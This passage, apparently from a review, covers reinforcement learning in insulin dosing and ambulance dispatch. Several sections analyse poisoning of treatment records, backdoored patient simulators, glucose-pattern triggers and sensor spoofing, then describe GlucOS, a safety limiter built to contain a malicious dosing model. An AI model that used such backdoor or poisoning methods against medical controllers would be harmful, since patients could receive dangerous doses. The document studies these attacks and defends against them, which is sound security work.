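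Later controllers often add safeguards outside the learned policy. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) combines an RL agent with one safety mechanism that guides its choices and another that corrects them. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines RL with model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the patient. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) identifies lack of clinical trust as a key barrier, because patients and doctors often can't tell why an RL agent chose a dose.

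### Trials with patients

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest published evidence that RL can help dose real patients. It describes a system called RL-DITR, which was tested at a hospital in Shanghai. The researchers trained it on the records of 12,981 inpatients with type 2 diabetes, covering 119,941 days of treatment. One neural network learned from these records to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to insulin, and the RL agent then trained on this "patient model" instead of on people. A second part of the agent's training rewarded it for staying close to the doses doctors had given, to keep it from trying extreme ones.

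Wang and colleagues first compared the system with 15 doctors on 40 past cases, using an expert panel's doses as the standard. The system's average error was 1.18 units, against 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior ones. They then used the system to treat 16 inpatients for five days. Doctors reviewed each recommendation and adopted 90.2%. Time in range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last. Time below 3.9 mmol/L hardly changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

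The trial was supervised but had no control group. The patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, eating hospital meals and seeing specialists every day, so many would probably have improved without the agent. Wang and colleagues also found in past records that patients had better glucose control when their doctors' doses were close to the agent's. This pattern could arise because stable patients are easier to treat and their doses are easier to predict.

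*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with a control group. The researchers randomly assigned 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals to a dosing system called iNCDSS or to senior doctors, and the system did about as well as the doctors. Some of the same researchers worked on both projects, but the paper describes iNCDSS only as machine learning, so the result can't be counted as evidence for RL. The same applies to the meal-dosing algorithm tested on 119 adults in Beijing in *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024).

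*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials of AI for insulin dosing, including the one by Ying and colleagues. Its descriptions of the seven systems do not mention RL. The review leaves out the Beijing trial, so it may have missed others. Its criteria excluded RL-DITR's trial, which had no comparison group.

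Two systems in the review, both for type 1 diabetes, use neural networks to control an insulin pump. The Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP) learned to copy an existing model predictive controller from about 4.5 million simulated days of that controller's decisions, not by trial and error. The network in AIDANET, which runs without meal announcements, also copies an earlier algorithm and is small enough to fit on a pump.

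| System | Method | Participants | Supervision | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR | RL from hospital records | 16 inpatients, type 2, 5 days | Doctors reviewed doses | First day of the trial | Time in range 85.5% on the last day, 61.4% on the first |
| iNCDSS | Machine learning, not described as RL | 149 inpatients, type 2, 5 days | Doctors confirmed doses | Senior doctors | Time in range 76.4%, against 73.6% |
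| Beijing meal-dosing algorithm | "Learning-based control", not described as RL | 119 adults, type 2 | Doctors supervised doses | Doctors | Median time in range 72.4%, against 71.2% |
| NAP | Neural network copying a controller | Adults, type 1, two 20-hour sessions | Hotel study | The original controller | Time in range 86.1%, against 87.3% |
| AIDANET | Neural network copying a controller | 6 adults, type 1, one week each way | Remote monitoring at home | Participants' usual closed loop | Mean glucose 161 mg/dL, against 168 |

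RL has also entered a closed-loop trial, where it handles one dosing decision and the existing algorithm handles the rest. Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists a randomised trial with a planned comparison, in 16 adults, of AIDANET and a version containing an RL-trained "bolus priming" component. Priming means giving part of a meal's insulin early, when the system detects that someone may have started to eat. The trial began in February 2025, and the entry was last updated that May, before any results.

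Other work has been tested only on real patient records. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes GLUCOSE, an offline RL agent trained on data from 5,228 patients. By the paper's estimates, the agent's policy would have earned a reward 1.29 higher than the clinicians' decisions on test patients from the same source, but only 0.39 higher on an outside group. A drop this large is a reason not to rely on results from one set of records. The estimates also depend on how patients would have responded to doses they never received.

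### What approved systems use

Most pumps that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved use PID or model predictive control. Fox and colleagues describe PID as the most common basis for commercial systems at the time, including Medtronic's hybrid closed loop. Many research systems use model predictive control, as does the Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump that the FDA cleared in 2022. Tandem's Control-IQ adjusts insulin based on predicted glucose 30 minutes ahead. The FDA has approved it for people with type 1 diabetes aged two and over, according to Medical Xpress' *Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency, study finds* (2024).

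Some approved systems adapt to their users. The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with the user's weight and adjusts its doses as it collects data. But a program can learn a person's insulin needs without RL, and the published descriptions of these products don't present their controllers as RL agents.

Neural networks may reach the market sooner. Tandem is collaborating on a 40-person trial of AIDANET, which Decentrialz's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET, an Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm* listed as recruiting in April 2026. Copying a trusted controller has a security advantage over training an RL agent from scratch, because developers can run the original on the same inputs and look for differences. In the NAP trial, the two programs' doses differed by an average of only 0.031 units per hour. However, this comparison would miss a backdoor whose trigger never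 appeared during testing, and running both programs permanently would give up some of the computing time the network saves.

### Poisoned treatment records

None of the trials above tested what would happen if an attacker had tampered with the training. The backdoor attacks described earlier have been shown only outside insulin dosing, but they suggest where a dosing agent might be vulnerable.

RL-DITR used hospital records both to build its patient model and to learn to imitate doctors' doses. If an attacker changed the records so that large doses seemed harmless in certain patients, the patient model would predict safe glucose levels for those doses and the agent would learn to recommend them. Imitating doctors would normally discourage this, but not if the attacker had also changed the recorded doses. Altering 5% of RL-DITR's dataset, the share needed for the CS-GBA attack, would mean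 changing about 6,000 days of treatment. This would be difficult to do by hand, but might not be difficult for someone who prepares the dataset.

Small changes could be hard to notice. The patient model's predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L (38 mg/dL) for test patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data, so a modest bias in a small group would barely affect the overall error. Wang and colleagues tested their system with random noise and missing values, but, as with the CityLearn battery agents, such tests provide little evidence about deliberate tampering.

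In hospitals, a doctor's approval is the main safeguard. A doctor would probably reject a dose ten times the usual size but might accept one that was 30% too high. Doctors in the iNCDSS trial adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. This high adoption rate is reassuring if the recommendations were good, but the trial provides almost no evidence about whether doctors would catch bad ones.

### A backdoored patient simulator

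For type 1 diabetes, the simulator is a more likely target, since many research groups train agents on the same one. The Daze attack works only if random actions lower the return, and random insulin doses probably would.

In Fox and colleagues' design, half of the policy network's output range means no insulin, and the other half runs up to about one normal meal bolus every five minutes. A uniformly random output would deliver a quarter of a meal bolus on average, so half an hour of random outputs would deliver one and a half meal boluses without a meal. Most of the harm would come an hour or two later, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ and five-minute steps, a reward two hours away still keeps 79% of its weight. Daze's central assumption therefore seems more plausible for insulin than for heating, although the delay might require longer periods of random dosing.

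If the agent controlled a real pump, a backdoor that triggered the maximum dose could make it deliver six meal boluses in half an hour. A limit outside the agent could prevent this, and GlucOS, covered in the next section, uses that approach to contain a malicious model. Ordinary controllers can also compensate for small dosing errors. *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* tested meal doses 30% too large in 12 adults, and the median participant spent no time below 70 mg/dL in the four hours afterwards. But that controller was working properly and could reduce the background insulin to compensate, whereas a backdoored agent might increase it.

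### Glucose patterns as triggers

A trigger could be an unusual sequence of glucose readings, perhaps two sharp rises a certain time apart. An attacker who can send false readings to the controller could produce it exactly. Someone who can only influence what the patient eats would have much less control, because the same meal raises glucose by different amounts on different days. Even with false readings, the attacker directly controls only half of what Fox and colleagues' agent observes. The other half is the record of insulin doses, which depends on the agent's earlier decisions. As with Huang and colleagues' robot, the attacker would probably have to train the backdoor on many variations.

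In a hybrid closed loop, an unusual carbohydrate entry would be a simpler trigger because it reaches the controller as an exact number. The attacker would need access to the app or would have to get the user to enter the number.

Triggers could also occur by accident. An agent that makes a decision every five minutes receives 288 observations a day, so 100,000 users would generate 28.8 million. A pattern that occurs once in a million observations would appear about 29 times a day among these users. Doctors and the manufacturer might then discover the backdoor, but only after it had harmed people. An attacker who wanted to target one person would need a much rarer pattern.

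### Attacks on glucose models and pumps

Researchers have attacked glucose-prediction models at run time. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024), Elnawawy and colleagues exploited a known weakness in the Bluetooth link between a glucose meter and an app to feed false values to the app's machine-learning model, which made its output wrong. The model wasn't an RL agent and the attack didn't alter its training, but the same access could deliver a trigger to a backdoored RL agent.

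A model that predicts glucose harms a patient only if someone acts on the prediction. A fully closed loop doses insulin automatically, so a false glucose reading could be more dangerous there. If one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, a reading that is 100 mg/dL too high could lead to two unnecessary units. PID and model predictive control carry the same risk because they also rely on the sensor.

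An attacker may be able to tamper with an insulin pump directly instead of fooling a model. In June 2019, the FDA warned that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to certain older Medtronic MiniMed pumps and change their settings, which could make them deliver too much insulin. Medtronic recalled the pumps because it could not adequately fix the problem with an update. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants to affect many patients at once, or who can reach the developer but not the pumps.

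### What the FDA expects

Since 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set cybersecurity requirements for new medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Manufacturers must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, provide security updates and give the FDA a list of the device's software components. FDA guidance also recommends that they analyse likely threats and test the device's security. The component list would help manufacturers find pumps that contain a compromised library, but it might not include a simulator used only to train the dosing policy, because the simulator is not part of the finished pump.

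A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review to change an approved model in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer of an AI device can instead seek advance approval for a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

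If an RL agent learned from its users' data, each update would give attackers another chance to poison it. A backdoored update could pass if testing measured only average glucose control. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices names data poisoning as a threat, which gives manufacturers a reason to check the source of new training data as well as the updated agent's performance. A manufacturer could also keep the learned policy fixed after approval and adjust only a few limited settings for each user. The system would lose some of the adaptability that attracts researchers to RL, but an attacker would have much less to corrupt.

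## GlucOS, an insulin system designed to contain a malicious model

A manufacturer may never find a backdoor in an insulin-dosing model, but it can limit how much insulin the model delivers. GlucOS, an iPhone app from the University of California, Davis, takes this approach. It reads a glucose monitor, runs a dosing model of the user's choice and controls an insulin pump. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) assume the model may be malicious, so they put a small amount of trusted code between it and the pump.

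### The model and the threat

The dosing model in GlucOS is a neural network that predicts meals, not an RL agent. It is similar to the detector by Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues. In a related draft, *Adaptability, Extensibility and Simplicity of the MetabolicOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and King describe what appears to be the same network. It has three layers and predicts how much glucose will be entering the blood an hour later. It learned from one person's past glucose readings and insulin doses, without rewards or trial and error.

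In their 2024 paper, Venugopalan and colleagues describe two ways a model could become dangerous. Someone could hide attack logic inside it (a backdoor) or manipulate what it observes. For the second, they imagine a restaurant that serves food with a carefully calculated amount of carbohydrate, so that accurate glucose readings lead the model to a harmful dose. They assume that a malicious model can request any dose.

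The protection does not depend on how the model was trained, because the trusted code limits the doses without examining the model. An agent trained on poisoned hospital records would face the same limit as one with edited weights. A poster by Venugopalan, Vijayanand and King (2024), also titled *GlucOS*, cites an RL policy for background insulin among the algorithms the design can support, but the researchers haven't reported running one.

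### A limit on how far the model can run ahead

Engineers have paired complex controllers with simple ones for decades. In the Simplex architecture, which Venugopalan and colleagues build on, a sophisticated program runs a machine until the machine nears an unsafe state, and then a simpler program takes over. With insulin, switching at that point could be too late, since a pump can't take back what it has delivered. GlucOS therefore limits how far the model's running total of insulin can depart from a simple controller's.

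The limit rests on the premise that all correct dosing algorithms deliver the same total insulin over a long enough period. Food and the body's own glucose production create a need for a certain amount of insulin, and algorithms differ mainly in when they deliver it. Suppose lunch requires 5 units. A model that predicts the meal might deliver 3 units at noon and 2 more by one o'clock, while a controller that waits for glucose to rise might spread the same 5 units between 12:30 and 3:30. By 3:30 the totals match. A model that is still far ahead many hours later has probably delivered too much. (The premise is only approximate. When glucose is very high, for example, the kidneys remove some of it in urine, so a slow controller may need slightly less insulin than a fast one.)

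Every five minutes, a trusted part of the app called the BioKernel sends recent glucose readings and doses to both the predictive model and a reactive PID controller, which responds only to measured glucose and insulin already delivered. Each proposes a pump rate for the next 30 minutes. The BioKernel adds up the insulin the model has delivered over the past three hours beyond what the reactive controller proposed. If the model is within its allowance, the BioKernel uses its rate. Otherwise, it lowers the rate to fit the allowance.

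In simplified form, the dose is

$$d_t = s_t + \min(m_t - s_t,\; 3B - H_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the reactive controller's proposed dose, $m_t$ is the model's, $B$ is the amount of background insulin needed per hour, and $H_t$ is the extra insulin from the past three hours. A separate lower bound stops the model from withholding too much.

The allowance is three hours of background insulin because the body keeps producing glucose even without food. If the model wrongly predicts a meal, the pump can stop background delivery while the body uses up the extra insulin.

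With background insulin of 1 unit an hour, the model can deliver about 3 extra units. The table shows a malicious model that requests 10 units every hour for someone who isn't eating. For simplicity, the table uses whole hours and assumes that the reactive controller proposes no insulin after accounting for the extra dose.

| Hour | Reactive controller proposes | Model requests | Pump delivers | Total delivered | Total needed | Units ahead |
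|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

In the fourth hour, the first overdose drops out of the three-hour window and the model can deliver another 3 units. The overdoses don't build up, but only because the reactive controller has stopped its own insulin. If the controller wrongly kept proposing 1 unit an hour, the pump would deliver 4, 1, 1 and 4 units, and the person would have received 6 extra units after four hours.

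The pump can provide another limit. *Security, extensibility, and redundancy in the Metabolic Operating System* (King, 2024) describes an earlier version of the system and recommends setting the pump's maximum rate to four times the background rate. Each temporary rate also expires after 30 minutes, so a pump that loses contact with the phone returns to normal background delivery.

### Checking the commands and the code

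The app communicates with the pump through a driver, a program of about 14,500 lines that turns an instruction such as "deliver 2 units" into messages the pump can read. A faulty or malicious driver could send the instruction twice. GlucOS therefore records each dosing instruction and compares it with the driver's messages before they reach the pump. If the driver adds, changes or drops an instruction, GlucOS blocks further commands and switches to manual dosing. If the driver drops an instruction to cancel a dose, GlucOS also sends the cancellation itself, because the pump would deliver more insulin during any delay.

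Venugopalan and colleagues tested this check on a real pump attached to a stuffed animal. It detected every change their modified driver made, although they don't report how many changes they tried. It raised no false alarms during a week of normal use by one person.

The researchers also used formal verification, which means proving that code meets a specification for all permitted inputs. They translated eight important functions by hand from Swift, the app's programming language, into Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. They then proved 31 properties, including that the pump rate can't be negative and that it must be zero if current or predicted glucose is at or below a shut-off level. In the process they found nine bugs, seven of which allowed invalid commands, such as a negative dose. None of the nine was in the core dosing algorithms.

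The proofs apply to the Dafny copy, so a mistake in copying could leave a bug in the app. To reduce this risk, Venugopalan and colleagues translated the code line by line and ran tests on both versions. The proofs show that the code enforces the limit, not that the limit is medically safe, and they assume that the user's settings are correct. If someone changed the background rate from 1 to 2 units an hour, the allowance would double to 6 units and the proofs would still hold.

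### When the body changes

Exercise can make a normal dose dangerous, because muscles absorb glucose without needing insulin. So can a pump tube that enters a vein, where insulin acts much faster. GlucOS looks for such changes with a rule that its developers call the biological invariant:

$$\Delta G_{\text{expected}} - \Delta G_{\text{actual}} \le 30 \text{ mg/dL}$$

Both terms are changes over 30 minutes, and a negative number means glucose fell. If GlucOS predicts that a runner's glucose will fall by 20 mg/dL but it falls by 55, the difference is −20 − (−55) = 35, so GlucOS stops insulin delivery. GlucOS resumes delivery if the difference returns to normal within two hours. Otherwise, it alerts the user and switches to manual dosing.

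The app can't measure true glucose exactly, so it allows for errors of 10% in the monitor and 1% in the pump. Two readings of 150, half an hour apart, could hide a true fall from about 165 to 135. The app therefore uses a stricter test than the rule itself and will sometimes stop insulin unnecessarily. (The paper says at one point that failing this test proves a violation of the true rule, but its derivation supports only the reverse: passing the test means that the true rule holds.)

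This check would not catch every malicious overdose. GlucOS includes the extra insulin when it calculates the expected fall in glucose, so expected and actual glucose match if the body responds normally. The biological invariant mainly protects the user when the reactive controller's assumptions about the body are wrong.

GlucOS relies on the user as the last line of defence. It fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of glucose readings and extends it by 15 minutes. If glucose falls steadily from 120 to 90 mg/dL in 20 minutes, the line reaches 67.5 mg/dL after another 15, and the app warns the user to eat sugar. At first the alerts needed an internet connection, but one participant missed them on a canoe trip, so the researchers moved the alerts into the BioKernel.

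### Simulated attacks

Venugopalan and colleagues tested the dose limit on 21 simulated patients, using a malicious model that output ten times the normal network's doses. Without the limit, average time in range fell from 88.44% to zero because the patients' glucose was always below 70 mg/dL, which would have killed real people. With the limit, time in range was 78.22%, above the 70% that the American Diabetes Association recommends. The reactive controller alone, with no predictive model, achieved 82.48%, or about one more hour in range per day than with the limited malicious model.

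Another test used a model that requested only a tenth of the normal dose. Without the limit, patients' blood glucose was above 180 mg/dL most of the time, but with it they stayed in range more than 70% of the time.

The main purpose of GlucOS is to prevent low glucose, and the 2024 paper sets a goal of less than 4% of time below 70 mg/dL. For the limited overdose attack, however, Venugopalan and colleagues report only average time in range, not how the other 21.78% was split between low and high glucose.

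Neither test used a backdoor. A model that always requests ten times too much uses up its allowance at the first opportunity, whereas a backdoored model could use its whole allowance when glucose was already falling. Venugopalan and colleagues chose extreme attacks because these do the most harm, which is a good reason when nothing limits the dose. But GlucOS would limit both models to the same 3 units, so a better-timed attack might be more dangerous.

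The limit also restricts models that aren't malicious. The table shows time in range without an attack, and how much of the network's improvement over the reactive controller remained with the limit in place.

| Age group | Reactive controller | Network without limit | Network with limit | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.25% | 93.49% | 92.88% | 88% |
| Adolescents | 81.98% | 85.23% | 82.38% | 12% |
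| Children | 77.31% | 86.60% | 85.42% | 87% |

Venugopalan and colleagues describe the loss as slight, which is true for adults and children, but adolescents lost nearly all the benefit of using a network. This may be because their meals needed more early insulin than the allowance permitted. If lunch required 8 units at once and background insulin was 1 unit an hour, the model could deliver only about 3 of those units early.

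### Seven people, but only one closed loop

Seven people with type 1 diabetes used GlucOS, but only one, whom the paper calls Bob, let it control his insulin. The other six were students who used only the low-glucose alerts, from June to August 2024. Their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, a drop of about 16 minutes a day, and all six improved. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking part and discussing their diabetes with the researchers every month. It also doesn't show how well users would respond during an attack.

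Sam King, one of the paper's authors, told UC Davis Health (2025) that he is Bob. He began using the closed loop in November 2023, at first with only the reactive controller. The main results for the neural network cover one week, from 31 January to 6 February 2024. His time in range rose from 96.3% with the reactive controller to 97.2% with the network, and his time below 70 mg/dL fell from 0.67% to zero. The poster gives the same time in range for the network but only 91.9% for the reactive controller, so the improvement was about one or about five percentage points, depending on the source.

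The paper also credits GlucOS with lowering Bob's A1C, a blood test that reflects average glucose over several months, to 5.8%. The neural network probably wasn't the main reason, because King had already reported a fall from 6.8% to 5.8% in a similar measure, estimated from glucose readings, while using an earlier version with alerts and before starting automatic dosing.

During the week with the network, the two programs proposed the same rate 33.0% of the time. The BioKernel used the network's rate 39.9% of the time and the reactive controller's 27.1%, so it chose the reactive controller's rate in about 40% of disagreements, even though nobody was attacking the system. Venugopalan and colleagues consider this a good balance between safety and performance. By July 2025, Bob had replaced the network with fixed rules.

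The biological invariant also stopped insulin fairly often. It was violated about 1,600 times over 90 days in 2024, or 9.0% of the time according to the paper. (Checking every five minutes would give 25,920 checks, and 1,600 is only 6% of that, so the paper may have counted differently.) The longest unbroken series of violations lasted 65 minutes, less than the two hours that would have switched Bob to manual dosing. The researchers examined one week in detail and found that exercise had caused all five violations that lasted 30 minutes or more.

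The university's ethics board classed Bob's use of GlucOS as "self evaluation" and exempted it from review. The researchers still checked his data every week and had rules for ending the study, for example if he spent 8% of a week below 70 mg/dL. But the experience of a single user who helped design the system provides little evidence about how safe it would be for other people.

### What could still go wrong

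Three extra units can still be dangerous. Suppose one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the model adds all three for someone at 100 mg/dL who hasn't eaten. If two units have taken effect and the body's glucose production has offset only one of them, glucose falls to about 50 mg/dL. GlucOS would stop delivery and warn the user, but a sleeping user might not respond. According to the 2024 paper, a wrong prediction could cause low glucose even with the limit in place.

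The threat model excludes tampering with the glucose monitor or pump hardware. A false reading would undermine several protections at once, because the reactive controller, the alerts and the biological invariant all use the same monitor. A reading 100 mg/dL too high could cause any controller to deliver 2 unnecessary units of insulin, and a malicious model could add 3 more. A second sensor or a finger-prick test could reveal the error, but GlucOS doesn't require either. Its software also couldn't protect a user whose pump didn't carry out its commands, a realistic concern given the 2019 recall of Medtronic pumps.

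Engineers could use the same approach for other learned controllers if they have a simple controller that works adequately and can measure how far the learned one departs from it. A home battery would be a good candidate, with a fixed charging schedule as the baseline and a limit on how much stored energy the agent could add or remove. The approach would be harder to apply to a transmission grid, because one bad switching decision could cause a blackout before the total departure grew large.

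As far as is known, no other researchers have published an evaluation of GlucOS. King reports that the paper appeared in 2026 at MobiSys, a conference on mobile computing, and he has made the code public, so others could test it. In *Glycemic Safety Tube*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) propose a different insulin controller, which enforces safety bounds without needing an accurate model of the patient. It could be useful as a trusted controller, but they do not evaluate GlucOS. According to UC Davis Health, a fully automated system of this kind would need multiple trials and FDA approval before patients could use it.

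## Ambulance dispatch and emergency department scheduling

Researchers have proposed RL for deciding which ambulance to send to a call, where idle ambulances should wait, and which patient a doctor in a crowded emergency department should see next. Unlike insulin control, which involves one patient, these decisions divide limited resources among many, so an ambulance sent to one patient is unavailable to the next.

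### Which ambulance to send

Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025), in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, cite a Canadian study in which each extra minute before defibrillation cut the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest by 23%. They report that dispatchers mainly follow fixed rules, such as sending the nearest free ambulance and returning it to the same station afterwards.

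Sending the nearest ambulance is best for the current caller, but it can increase the total response time across all callers. Suppose a call comes from between a busy zone and a quiet zone, each with one ambulance. The busy zone's ambulance could arrive in 5 minutes and the quiet zone's in 7. While the chosen ambulance is away, the service expects 0.5 calls from the busy zone and 0.1 from the quiet one. The remaining ambulance takes 6 minutes to reach a call in its own zone and 14 minutes to reach one in the other. Sending the nearer ambulance gives a total expected response time of 5 + (0.5 × 14) + (0.1 × 6) = 12.6 minutes. Sending the farther one gives 7 + (0.5 × 6) + (0.1 × 14) = 11.4 minutes, so the current caller waits 2 minutes longer but the expected total is 1.2 minutes lower.

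An RL agent can learn to make this trade-off. The state contains the location of the call and the status of every ambulance, the action is the ambulance to send, and the reward is the negative of the response time. *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning* (Hua and Zaman, 2020) estimates the value of the state just after each decision, when the location of the call no longer matters. With ten ambulances that are each free or busy and 50 possible call locations, this reduces the number of states from 51,200 to 1,024. In the paper's numerical experiments, the learned policy did better than one that considers only the current call.

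*Ambulance Dispatch via Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a neural network and trains one policy for each ambulance centre. The agent observes the distribution of free ambulances, requests and waiting times, and its reward includes the patient's wait and the trip time. It trains in a simulator calibrated with real data.

Some of the best results come from methods that resemble RL but aren't. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer used San Francisco's 911 records to work out what the best decisions would have been if every later call had been known. They then trained a model to imitate those decisions using only what a dispatcher would know at the time. The model reduced the mean response time by up to 30% across several scenarios, compared with current practice. They put the gains from an older family of methods at only 7% to 10% in comparable set-ups.

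*Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026) examines when to send two ambulances to a cardiac arrest in case traffic delays the first. Its method, developed with Hong Kong's fire service, learns travel times from past trips and sends a second ambulance only when it is likely enough to help. On historical records and in simulation, the method balanced response times against ambulance use better than fixed territories or Google's travel-time estimates did. It also uses prediction followed by optimisation, without trial and error.

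### Where idle ambulances wait

Services may be reluctant to let software send any ambulance but the nearest, since someone would have to explain the delay to the patient's family. Choosing where idle ambulances wait is less contentious. Sivagnanam, Pettet and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing*, kept the nearest-ambulance rule and trained deep RL agents only to choose which depots idle ambulances wait at.

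One of their Nashville tests had about $10^{33}$ possible ways to place the ambulances, so they divided the city into regions and split the decision between two levels. After each dispatch, the agent for that region receives the time each remaining ambulance would take to reach each depot and the number of calls expected nearby. Its network scores every pairing of ambulance and depot, and a conventional matching program assigns at most one ambulance to each depot so that the total score is highest. The reward depends on the response time to the next call.

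When predicted call rates change, a higher-level agent moves ambulances between regions. Response times to single calls say little about whether the regions are well balanced, so this agent instead learns to minimise

$$\sum_g \lambda_g Q_g$$

where $\lambda_g$ is the predicted call rate in region $g$ and $Q_g$ is the regional agent's own estimate of response time there. A region with more predicted calls therefore counts for more.

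Sivagnanam and colleagues trained the agents on 50 sequences of calls sampled from each city's history and tested them on ten others. They mainly compared the agents with a planner based on Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures before each decision.

| | Nashville | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Source of calls | Emergency response records | Public records of road collisions |
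| Depots | 36 | 34 |
| Hospitals | 9 | 14 |
| Usual number of ambulances | 26 | 25 (assumed) |
| Average calls per sequence | 1,907 over 11 days | 240 over 9 days |
| Average time saved per call, compared with tree search | 5 seconds with five regions, 13 seconds with seven | 10 seconds |

The average response time in Nashville was about 4.8 minutes, so the saving was between 2% and 5%. The gain over current practice would be larger, because services now do something close to leaving each ambulance at a fixed depot, which gave longer response times than tree search in Nashville. The agents also reached a decision in 0.22 seconds. Tree search took about three minutes, and part of the city might have no ambulance nearby during that time.

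The Seattle result is weaker evidence because its simulated calls came from collision records, which leave out heart attacks, falls and most other reasons for calling an ambulance. These records produced only 27 calls a day for 25 ambulances, compared with 173 a day for 26 in Nashville. Both simulations assumed that crews spend exactly 20 minutes treating each patient at the scene.

Deep RL doesn't guarantee a good result. Sivagnanam and colleagues adapted an earlier deep RL method for moving ambulances, by Ji and colleagues (2019), and its response times were about 50% longer than those of their own agents. When they trained a single agent for all of Nashville instead of dividing the city, response times rose by 66 seconds. Allen, Pearn and Monks (2021) tested several deep RL agents in *Developing an OpenAI Gym-compatible framework and simulation environment*, and all of them beat random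 placement, which no service uses. *Dynamic ambulance redeployment based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) reports better results than the best existing methods in a simulator built from calls in Nanjing in 2016 and 2017.

### Which patient to see next

When patients arrive at an emergency department, a nurse usually assigns each one a triage category based on urgency, often with a target time for seeing a doctor. Suppose a doctor becomes free while two patients are waiting. The more urgent patient has waited 10 minutes of a 30-minute target and needs a 40-minute consultation. The other has waited 55 minutes of a 60-minute target and needs 10 minutes. If the doctor sees the more urgent patient first, the other waits 95 minutes in total and misses the target. If the doctor sees the less urgent patient first, that patient waits 55 minutes and the more urgent one waits 20, so both targets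 are met.

For an RL agent, the state would be the number of patients in each category, how long they have waited and which doctors are free. The action would be choosing which patient to see next, and the reward would subtract points for waiting, with a larger penalty for urgent cases. Without this weighting, an agent that minimised only the average wait would keep choosing quick, minor cases and leave complicated patients until last.

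*Machine learning-based patient selection in an emergency department* (2022) uses a trained classifier instead of RL for this decision. Patients wait in eight queues, one for each combination of triage category and first or second consultation, and the classifier picks the queue from which the doctor takes the next patient. In most simulated settings, the classifier did better than an established rule that raises a patient's priority as they wait, mainly by reducing total waiting while meeting about as many targets.

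*Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) simulates resource allocation in a children's heart-ultrasound department and cites an earlier paper on scheduling emergency patients with deep RL. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (2026) concerns a later bottleneck, when patients who need to stay in hospital occupy the emergency department until a ward bed is free. If these patients can't leave, even the best choice of whom to treat next can't help much.

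### What services use today

None of these projects reports deep RL making decisions in a live ambulance service or emergency department. The ambulance studies that use RL have tested it only in simulation, although several build their simulators from real calls. Replaying old calls can't replace a simulator, because moving an ambulance can change which vehicle answers later calls.

IIT Kanpur's *Adaptive Routing* describes an RL system for emergency response that its developers trained on real call records and now offer to emergency services. It still needs a short pilot and integration with a service's dispatch software. New York's ambulance system relies largely on fixed rules and fixed waiting places, according to NationGraph's *NYC's Overwhelmed Ambulance System Is Getting an AI Upgrade*. A University of Southern California team plans to add machine learning that forecasts calls and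 travel times, which is not in itself RL.

Some services already use software to position ambulances. Suppliers may call it AI, but much of it relies on older optimisation methods. One example is a compliance table, which lists where ambulances should wait depending on how many are free. It might list five depots to cover when five ambulances are free, and four when only four are. The table is calculated in advance from expected demand, and dispatchers can read it, so they can question a strange recommendation more easily than one from a neural network.

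### Three false calls a day

Sivagnanam and colleagues tested their Nashville agents with random errors of up to about 20% in predicted call rates and travel times, and response times hardly changed. Like the test of the CityLearn battery agents, this one doesn't cover an attacker, who can skew every error in the same direction.

Suppose zone A has six calls a day and zone B has four, and the service has one spare ambulance to place. A call takes 6 minutes if it comes from the zone where the ambulance stands and 14 if it comes from the other. Placing the ambulance in A gives a mean response time of

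$$\frac{6 \times 6 + 4 \times 14}{10} = 9.2 \text{ minutes}$$

Now suppose someone adds three false calls a day to the records for B. The agent learns from six calls in A and seven in B, so it moves the ambulance to B, and the mean for real calls becomes

$$\frac{6 \times 14 + 4 \times 6}{10} = 10.8 \text{ minutes}$$

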